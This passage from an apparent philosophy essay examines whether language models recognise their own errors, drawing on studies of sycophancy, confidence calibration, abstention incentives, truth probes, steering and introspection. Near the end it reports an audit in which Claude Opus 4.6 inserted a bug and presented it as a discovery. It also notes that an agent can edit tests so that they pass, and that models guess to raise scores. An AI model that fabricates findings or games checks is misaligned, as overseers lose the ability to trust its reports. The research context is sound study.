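A user's doubt can also make a model change its answer, as it did in two studies that Agolli cites. Laban and colleagues (2023) found that challenges such as "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. If a model gives up the correct answer "Canberra" under such pressure as readily as the wrong answer "Sydney", its apology for "Sydney" is not evidence that it found a mistake.

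But changing an answer because someone disagrees isn't always unreasonable. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that a model's answer has a chance p of being right. An adviser who is right with probability q, and who makes mistakes independently of the model, then says that the other answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model's answer is right becomes

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

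Suppose an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with a model's answer. If the answer had a 0.8 chance of being correct before the disagreement, that chance drops to about 0.63, and the model should keep it. If the chance was 0.6, it drops to about 0.39, and the model should switch. A contrary opinion from a fairly reliable person is new information, even if it comes without reasons. A challenge that follows every answer, right or wrong, carries no information, and a model that can identify such a challenge should ignore it.

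Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested whether models revise their answers as Bayes' rule prescribes. They measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Contrary advice easily changed answers below a certain level of confidence but hardly ever changed those above it. The models gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. They also became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it earlier.

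How strongly a model favoured its answer affected whether it changed that answer, so the models weren't simply agreeing with whoever spoke last. But the response-strength model of the rats' behaviour can also explain this. When the user's words strengthen a rival answer, it replaces a weakly favoured one, just as declining replaces a weak lever response. This explanation doesn't require the language model to register that its answer was false. Better evidence that a model recognised its error would be that, after giving up "Sydney", it also stopped placing the parliament there.

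### False beliefs in the first person

For Davidson, a creature that recognises its own error must grasp the difference between what someone believes and what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish the two in what they say about other people. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions.

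One kind of task tests whether a model acknowledges a belief that the user has stated. For example, a user might write that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and then ask whether she believes this. The right answer is yes, because the question is about her belief. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when the user's belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

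*The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, an article from Science Media Centre Spain, reports that the newest models were more than 90 per cent reliable at telling whether a statement was true. They went wrong because the falsity of a belief interfered with their answers about whether the user held it. A model that denies that a user believes something false may do so because it has detected the falsehood, so these scores measure nearly the reverse of what the headline could suggest, which is that the models missed the users' mistakes.

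The models confused whether someone believes a claim with whether the claim is true, but much less often for third parties than for the user. The public *Belief in the Machine* leaderboard, which reports results from the earlier version, shows them answering correctly about other people's beliefs in 80.7 per cent of cases and about the user's in 54.4 per cent. A model that consistently treated "She believes it" as if it meant "It is true" would lack the idea of a false belief, and on Davidson's account it could not recognise its own errors. Such a model should fail in both cases, though. A likelier explanation is that post-training rewards models for correcting users' misconceptions. Someone who writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia usually wants to know whether it is, and people rarely ask a stranger to tell them what they believe.

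This also limits what success on the test can show. A program that searched the user's message for the sentence in the question, and answered yes when it found it, would get a perfect score without any idea of truth or belief. More importantly, the test concerns the user's beliefs, whereas Davidson's man finds that his own belief about the coin was false. A model could describe other people's false beliefs perfectly and still never treat one of its earlier outputs as mistaken. (GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 have both had successors since, so their scores needn't hold for current models.)

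### Stated confidence

Models can also express doubt about an answer without changing it, by giving a probability that it is correct. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80 per cent of the answers it rates at 80 per cent are correct. A model can be calibrated without being able to detect its errors. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every answer a probability of 80 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A measure such as AUROC is more useful for testing error detection, because it depends only on whether right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones.

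Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence tracks. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". It did not know about this choice when it stated its confidence. Kumaran tested four models without reasoning traces on each of two sets of multiple-choice questions.

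When the models chose their confidence from a list of ten labels, the labels only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC scores between 0.53 and 0.65. The labels were better at predicting which answers the model would later withhold, by a median of 0.13. The probability the model gave its chosen option predicted correctness better than the labels did, with scores from 0.62 to 0.80. Kumaran found that the stated confidence of four reasoning models also tracked commitment to an answer more closely than correctness.

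A simpler explanation might account for part of this. If a model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below a cut-off, its stated confidence would almost perfectly predict which answers it withheld, even if that confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether an answer was correct. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer.

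In Brandom's terms, this resembles a speaker's willingness to make a claim more than her entitlement to it. The finding shows that we can't take a model's "I'm 90 per cent sure" as a report of how likely its answer is to be true. Models may still make judgments, since people also sound sure for reasons unconnected with their evidence.

In all eight combinations, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so they detected some errors. But the difference was small, between 0.03 and 0.22, compared with 0.60 for the more successful of the two invented models.

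Hedging in prose is even weaker evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by language models with 150 by people and found that the models used twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without saying what is uncertain. But the models had been instructed to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which may have encouraged such phrases, and Bakhshi didn't test whether the hesitant claims were more often false.

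### Why models guess

People who aren't sure of an answer can withhold judgment. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A person who gave three different dates would seem to be guessing, and it would be strange to say she had judged each in turn to be his birthday.

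Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to the way developers train and test models. Pretraining produces some of them, because a model can't work out a birthday it has rarely seen from patterns in the text. On their analysis, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is now a less typical mistake than giving a false date in an obscure person's life.

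Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will on average outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know", even if its guesses are rarely right. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way, and developers choose between models partly by their scores.

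Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct

t / (1 − t)

points for each wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, but the later published version has 3.) As in the earlier example of training with a 3-point penalty, answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above 0.75. A model with a 90 per cent chance can expect to gain 0.6 points by answering. For t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

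On this argument, a false output may not be a false judgment, even in a system that can judge. A student who has to fill in every blank may write "Sydney" without believing it, and her teacher will learn only that she preferred it to a blank. In Frege's terms, she has put down a content without acknowledging its truth. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always in "test-taking" mode. If they are right, many confident outputs resemble the student's guess, and we can't identify which ones with a test that rewards guessing. OpenAI's summary of this work, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

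### Raising the cost of a mistake

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain when the instructions set a high penalty for mistakes. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11 (about 91 per cent) confident. The threshold rises to about 99 per cent at a penalty of 100.

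The penalties had little effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, the models still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51 per cent, but when the penalty was 10 or more, it made the choice its stated confidence justified, to answer or abstain, in only 19 per cent of cases. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Agolli cites this study as evidence that a model's stated confidence does not guide its decisions to abstain.

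Wang and colleagues also had software decide whether to answer, based on the model's stated confidence. This raised the scores of all ten models on the hard questions, and they take this to show that the models had useful information that they failed to use. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even with the software deciding, every model's average score stayed below zero, and a model that never answered would score zero. The software may have helped mainly by stopping the models from answering, without separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The models' stated confidence was also badly calibrated on these questions. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated 91 per cent confidence on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

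Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. All four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of their attempted answers were right.

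The two studies used different questions, different instructions and mostly different kinds of model. Many of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were small, cheap versions. Kalai and colleagues promised credit for abstaining, which has the same mathematical effect as a penalty but may be easier to follow. Any of these differences could explain why only one group of models responded to the stakes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by Kumaran and other colleagues, suggests that at least some models can respond. When the instructions set no threshold, Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. The researchers measured this confidence without asking the model to state it. When the instructions set a higher threshold, the model abstained more often.

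Kalai and colleagues also tried a way to find doubtful answers without outside information. A model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models and improved their scores at every penalty above zero. A model that gave three birthdays to the same man would fail this check. But the check can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and a disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one.

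Abstention is an indirect test of judgment, because deciding whether to answer depends on the stakes as well as on what seems true. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia may say so in a pub quiz but refuse to bet her house on it, even though her belief hasn't changed. Likewise, a model that answers regardless of the penalty for errors may have a good estimate of its chance of being right but fail to take the penalty into account.

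## What internal states show about a model's errors

Whether a model answers or abstains depends on more than what it takes to be true, so some researchers examine the network itself. They have far better access to it than psychologists have to a monkey's brain. They can read every number in the network, change one and run the same conversation again, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

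### Training a probe for truth

A network processes text in stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The next layer updates this vector using information from earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the vector alone, such as whether a sentence is true.

To train one, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". They feed each statement to the model and record the vector for its last token at a chosen layer. They then adjust the probe's weights until it separates the two groups of vectors, and test it on statements that it hasn't met. A common kind of probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as

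σ(w · h + b),

where h is the vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results, and σ again turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the weights were 1.5 and −1, and b was −0.5. If the Canberra sentence produced the vector (2, 1), the total would be 1.5 and the probe would give 0.82. If the Sydney sentence produced (0.5, 1.5), the total would be −1.25 and the probe would give 0.22.

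A good score on new statements shows that the vectors for true and false statements differ in some regular way, but the probe may be detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers have to use statements with settled answers. The true ones are usually also easy to verify online and widely believed in the West, and a probe that detected either property would score just as well.

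Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes in 2023 that were very accurate, but the statements they used contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. This could happen if, for example, a probe detected only whether a city and the word "capital" belong together. It would mark both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as true, so it would be right half the time on an even mix of plain and negated sentences.

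Even if a probe did detect truth, that would not show that the model uses the information. Tree rings record which years were dry, though the tree makes no use of that record. Likewise, a vector inside a model can record whether a sentence is true without any later layer using that information.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

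The first is accuracy. The probe's readings of the state should be mostly true on questions we expect the model to get right. They compare this to interpreting a stranger who speaks an unknown language. We start with questions like whether it is raining, not with monetary policy, and assume the stranger is mostly right about them. Davidson thought nobody could interpret a believer without that assumption.

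The second standard, coherence, covers the logical relations between statements. If the state marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, and "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a statement without changing its meaning shouldn't change how the state marks it. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state would not mark both answers as true.

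Uniformity requires the same kind of state to do this whether the topic is cities, numbers or plants. Finally, use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text, as a believer relies on a belief.

Probes trained to label statements as true only when they are true are hard to use for finding false judgments. If such a probe labels "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, either the model has a false belief or the probe has misread the model, and the probe's accuracy score doesn't show which. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest establishing that a method is reliable on true beliefs before using it to look for false ones. The use standard can also help. If the model also places the parliament in Sydney, and stops doing so when researchers alter the state that the probe reads, the model probably does have the false belief.

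The evidence that models represent truth uniformly is mixed at best. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false sentences about cities was different for plain and negated sentences. Agolli reports a similar difficulty in a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, whose probes for wrong answers worked poorly on sets of questions they weren't trained on. Most of what did carry over was available from the probabilities the model gave its own answer. But Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly a standard of convenience. A model could keep track of truth in different ways for different subjects and still have beliefs, though researchers would find them hard to read.

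### What a probe finds and what the model says

Orgad and colleagues also compared their probes with the models' own assessments. Agolli reports that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.85 for one model on one set of questions, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave the 0.74 mentioned earlier. So the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own assessment did. Kumaran similarly found that answer probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

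The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong. It may have learned something specific to those questions, which would also explain why it did worse on other questions. It might, for example, have detected only how obscure a question was. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probe still separates "Sydney" from "Canberra" as answers to the same question.

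Suppose a state in the network differs when the model's answer is false, although the model gives the answer anyway. A researcher can use this difference, but the model may not, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model knew better. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's output changes.

### Changing a state to change the answer

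Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true and altered the states that seemed to encode its truth. If such changes regularly make a model's answers worse, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as evidence that the model uses those states. They would also like to see effects on more than whether the model answers "true" or "false". In their imagined example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. Researchers then push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its practical reasoning. A general test is harder to design, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. True beliefs would also help a model that was trying to deceive its user.

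Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that prepare a model to say particular words. They started by computing, for each layer ℓ, the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector for the same or a later token. The fraction measures how much h_final,t′ would change if h_ℓ,t changed slightly, and E averages this over tokens and a thousand texts. The researchers used J_ℓ to obtain a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Across many contexts, pushing a vector in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. The researchers define a vector's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions can account for.

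The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the text nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the model's middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the most likely answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger test with 50 questions that needed an unstated step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unstated step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "ant" changed the answer only because it contained some of the direction for "6".

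A single swap could also change several answers at once. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when the text asked about France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the researchers got the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Brandom would expect a claim to have such consequences, and a state that affected only the word "Sydney" would be a poor candidate for a belief about Australia. But the swaps changed which country or animal the network was working with, and didn't show that any state marks a whole statement as true. They are therefore better evidence that a model uses content than that it acknowledges truth.

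Gurnee and colleagues also tested which parts of a probe affect the answer. They built probes for the unstated steps without using the word directions, then split each probe into its J-space component and the rest. The J-space component made up about 10 to 15 per cent of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the swap from affecting the J-space component at later stages. A probe can therefore depend mostly on parts of a vector that contribute little to the answer.

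### Asking a model about a planted concept

If a model says that it is unsure or has noticed a mistake, it may only be imitating what people write about themselves. To avoid this problem, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave several Claude models internal states whose content he knew and asked the models about them. He made a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the network's vector just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average vector for other words. He then told the model that researchers might have injected a thought into its network and asked whether it detected anything, adding the "dust" vector while the model processed the question.

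Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength Lindsey found. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. A report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of an injection, although the model missed most injections.

An injected vector might just make the model more likely to say "dust", which wouldn't require it to detect anything. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. He also found that injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions it normally answered no. In another version, he invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention dust either way. It still detected the injected concept in 18 per cent of trials.

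The failures were often strange. When "ocean" was injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting any thought, then wrote that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it fixate on the concept or produce nonsense. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Pretrained models did no better than their false-alarm rate would predict, so post-training seems to matter. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the vivid details in their successful reports.

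Lindsey requires four things of introspection. A report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the state it describes, and that dependence has to run through the network rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own before describing it. He says he has only indirect evidence for the last requirement. Crystal and Foote set much the same requirement for monkeys, which must represent their memory as weak rather than merely respond to the weakness.

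Another of his experiments comes closer to showing a model disown a mistake. He asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, then forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If he injected the concept of bread into its processing of the original sentence, it was less likely to call the word an accident, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, didn't have this effect. Whether the model called the word an accident therefore depended partly on an earlier state of the network, not only on the text of the conversation.

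Davidson's man also compares his present situation with an earlier state, the belief that there was a coin in his pocket. But he checks that belief against what is in his pocket, whereas the model compared a word only with what it had been about to say. A model could mean to say "Sydney" and be wrong, or disown "Canberra" because someone else had inserted it. A researcher could test for something closer to error recognition by forcing the answer "Canberra" on a model that was about to say "Sydney" and seeing whether it disowned the true answer.

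### What a network uses without reporting

The J-space helps explain why a model might use information that it doesn't report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of a person's brain activity that she can describe and reason with deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for concepts such as sports and countries into a J-space component and a remainder, and found that the J-space component typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they asked a model to think of an item and name it, swapping the J-space component for another item's put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

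In another experiment, the researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The network evidently had information about the language in some other form, which guided its writing and helped it detect the French sentence but didn't determine what it reported.

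A question may bring information into the J-space that was missing from it. The models could break lines of text at about the right width although no number was active in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and affected the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" might similarly bring information about an answer into a form that the model can report. But these experiments concerned languages and line lengths, so they don't explain why Orgad's probe did better than the models' own assessments.

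Gurnee and colleagues did study some errors directly, by inserting mistakes into Sonnet 4.5's replies, such as the wrong capital for a country or a false claim about what an imagined person would prefer. The model defended the inserted answer 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise nearly always corrected it or ended its reply. This looks far better than the results for the models with large blind spots in Tsui's experiments, although the replies that simply ended left the mistake uncorrected.

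Inserted preferences had a different effect. When the researchers made the model choose an option that it normally rejected, the direction for "BUT" became strongly active, yet in 88 per cent of cases the model then argued for that option. These choices had no agreed answer, so they were not factual errors, but the result shows that a state associated with objection can be active in a network that then outputs a defence. If the same can happen with facts, a model that leaves "Sydney" uncorrected may still have registered that something was wrong.

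In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The direction for "fake" was active while it did this. The output was false, but calling it a false judgment would be odd, because the evidence suggests the network represented the bug as made up.

Gurnee and colleagues also told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about certain things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always became active anyway. The word "damn" also became active in 82 per cent of trials, compared with only 30 per cent for the pretrained version of the model. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was detecting its failure, which would be a kind of error recognition that did not appear in its output. They admit that the instruction itself, rather than the failure, may have triggered the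 word.

### Agolli's three kinds of information

Agolli distinguishes three relations a system can have to information about its own errors. The system contains the information if someone could recover it from the system's internal states, with a probe, for example. It uses the information if the information affects which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when challenged. The information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. Agolli argues that an AI system might use information that isn't available to its self-assessment, whereas we tend to assume that people can assess their conclusions using whatever they use to keep them on track.

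His main example is an AI agent that examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator can't point to a mistake, and the warning is misleading in this case. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes that the function is unsafe. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

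Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when its self-assessment rejects one of its beliefs. Some hold that the warning defeats the evidence in the code, so the agent should give up the belief. Developers could build this in as a "veto" that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli objects that even if a rational agent never holds both attitudes, it doesn't follow that the belief is the one to drop. Michael Titelbaum would have the agent drop its mistaken self-assessment instead. Others, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, think both attitudes can be justified at once.

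The best argument for the veto is practical. If most warnings are right and an agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better to heed them all. Heeding only the accurate ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that people can normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. Agolli replies that a machine might do it well enough. The process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use a signal about the quality of the reasoning that is unavailable to the process that assesses the conclusion.

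### When the self-assessment is the worse judge

Agolli supports this with the earlier example of 1,000 challenged conclusions. He supposes that 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping an unsound one loses 1, and dropping a conclusion earns nothing. An agent that heeds every warning scores 0, and one that ignores every warning scores 100 − 900 = −800.

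Now suppose the agent has a signal that is present for 95 per cent of the sound conclusions and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 unsound ones and scores 50. More generally, keeping conclusions by the signal beats dropping them all if the signal is more than

(1 − π)w / (πv)

times as likely to be present for a sound conclusion as for an unsound one. Here π is the proportion of challenged conclusions that are sound, v is the value of keeping a sound one, and w is the cost of keeping an unsound one. In the example this threshold is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely to be present for a sound conclusion.

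The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has a different clue, such as the result of a fallible check on the reasoning. It approves a conclusion when the check is favourable. The 1,000 conclusions divide as follows:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | favourable | 38 | 1 | keeps | approves |
| present | unfavourable | 57 | 44 | keeps | rejects |
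| absent | favourable | 2 | 19 | drops | approves |
| absent | unfavourable | 3 | 836 | drops | rejects |

The self-assessment is right about most of the 1,000 conclusions, but a veto makes a difference only in the second row, where the self-assessment disagrees with the agent's conclusion. In those cases the self-assessment is wrong more often than right, and the veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. Its overall accuracy is therefore little evidence of how reliable it is when it disagrees.

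Its rejections are still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose the agent later reports the conclusions it has kept, with the same points at stake, and can give up 0.2 points to have one checked first. Nearly half of the conclusions in the second row are unsound. Checking them all leaves the agent with 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, compared with 13 if it reports them unchecked. Only one conclusion in the first row is unsound, so checking that row would use more points than it saved. The agent does best if it keeps the disputed conclusions and has them checked, while still judging them unjustified.

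Agolli also imagines the opposite case, in which an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries in the ledger share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent's self-assessment is right to find the conclusion unsupported, and the agent should withdraw it. Both agents have the same kind of conflict between conclusion and self-assessment, so the conflict alone can't show which is mistaken. Agolli also warns against training systems simply to make their conclusions and self-assessments agree, because a self-assessment that approved everything would meet that goal. He proposes that a rejection should lead to further scrutiny, and that it should force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that such withdrawals help the agent separate sound conclusions from unsound ones.

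A critic could answer that the real fault is that the self-assessment lacks access to the signal. Agolli agrees that giving it access would often be the best repair. The self-assessment would then reflect that conclusions in the second row are more likely to be sound than not, and the conflict would disappear. He argues against repairing the agent by making it follow a self-assessment that lacks this information.

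It is also uncertain whether any existing model is like the agent in Agolli's example. The probe experiments concern whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them is sound, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Agolli says that no study has yet measured a signal for soundness, and he proposes to look for one by intervening on the network. If researchers altered the signal, the agent's decisions to keep conclusions should change but its self-assessments should not. If they changed the evaluator's record instead, the self-assessments should change, but the agent should still keep conclusions for which the signal was strong. These results would still leave open whether the two states belong to one agent.

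### Responding to error and recognising it

Agolli's example doesn't refute Davidson, who requires only that a thinker be able to recognise errors. An agent that judges its own conclusions unjustified has at least some of that ability. The example also doesn't refute Smith's claim that someone who judges gives up a representation when it doesn't match the world, because the evaluator told the agent that its investigation was probably defective, not that the function was safe.

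The example counts against treating self-correction as the mark of judgment. The agent kept repeating that the function was unsafe after conceding that it had no justification, and keeping the conclusion was more reliable than withdrawing it. Someone who read only the agent's outputs might think the repetition showed that it never really took the function to be unsafe. Conversely, if a model withdraws a true answer and says "I was wrong", the withdrawal may be its only mistake.

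An agent could also respond to errors without recognising any. If we removed the self-assessment from Agolli's agent but left the signal, the agent would still keep the same 140 conclusions and score 50. It couldn't tell which of them most needed checking, so its best policy would be to check all 140 before reporting them. That would add 95 − 28 = 67 points, for a total of 117, compared with 123.8 with the self-assessment. On these invented figures, most of the agent's success comes from responding to bad reasoning, and judging that its reasoning may be bad adds a little more.

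Davidson could say that the reduced agent has no beliefs, however well it performs, because nothing in it represents the difference between what it holds to be true and what is true. Burge and Dretske would not require a believer to represent that difference. The figures can't settle this disagreement because it is about what a belief is, not how well an agent performs. But they do make it hard to defend Davidson's condition by arguing that a creature without the idea of error couldn't keep its conclusions in order.

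According to Agolli, an agent believes a claim if it uses the claim as a premise, not just as a working hypothesis, and if this guides what it does. By that standard, to find out whether a model believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, we should ask what else it inferred from "Sydney" and whether altering the internal state that produced that answer would have changed those inferences. Its reply to "Are you sure?" would also be evidence, but not always the best evidence.

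## Correction from outside the model, and who would be judging

Systems in everyday use don't always have to rely on intrinsic self-correction. A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, can read the error message when its program fails. A search tool can return a page about Canberra, and a user can object. Any of these can expose a mistake that a model wouldn't find by rereading its own answer. But when a correction depends on a test, a page or another person, it is less clear whether anything has corrected itself.

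### Two ways to report 3.2 mg of lead

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". In a laboratory, it comes from an assay, a test that measures how much of a substance is in a sample. The staff calibrate the instrument against known standards and keep a log. If the sample had contained 5 mg, the reading would have been different, and if the instrument had drifted, the log or a later check could have revealed it. A language model without tools might produce the same sentence because similar reports tend to contain such numbers. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but the amount of lead in the sample affects the reported number only in the laboratory.

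Reynolds calls an output answerable to the extent that a mismatch with the facts can affect what an "arrangement" produces, accepts or withdraws. An arrangement is the model together with any prompts, records, tools and reviewers that can affect the answer to a particular question. Even a late audit can provide some answerability.

A model with no tools can also inherit answerability from its training text, which comes from people who measured things, argued and corrected each other. "Canberra" may be a likely answer partly because editors removed "Sydney" from earlier drafts. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It requires that people made those corrections to match the facts. Propaganda is corrected too, but its editors may have been enforcing a party line. A model also can't inherit corrections made after its training ends. If Australia moved its capital tomorrow, a model that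 worked only from its training would go on producing "Canberra". Live answerability requires some way for the change to affect the answer.

Reynolds doesn't dispute that a model's states can be about the world. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a state misrepresents Australia's capital, the system might have no way to detect the error.

### What a correction needs

A system has corrective control when it can detect and repair a new mismatch with the facts. Reynolds lists five things that this requires:

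1. Target access: changes in the facts reach the system.
2. Detectability: the system can register a mismatch against some standard.
3. Independence: the check doesn't merely repeat the error it is supposed to catch.
4. Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response.
5. Effective uptake: the system can improve the output in time.

A failed software test can provide all five. Suppose a coding agent writes a function to average a list of numbers but divides the total by one less than the length of the list. For 2, 4 and 6 the function returns 6, and a test that checks for 4 fails. The failure shows which function is wrong, and the agent can rewrite it and run the test again. But if the agent also wrote the test and made the same mistake there, the test will check for 6 and the function will pass. An agent that can edit the test can also make it pass without fixing the function.

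An agent can also undermine a check by altering the thing being tested. In the audit mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. Running the altered software would have confirmed the report, and only a comparison with the original would have shown that the model had inserted the bug.

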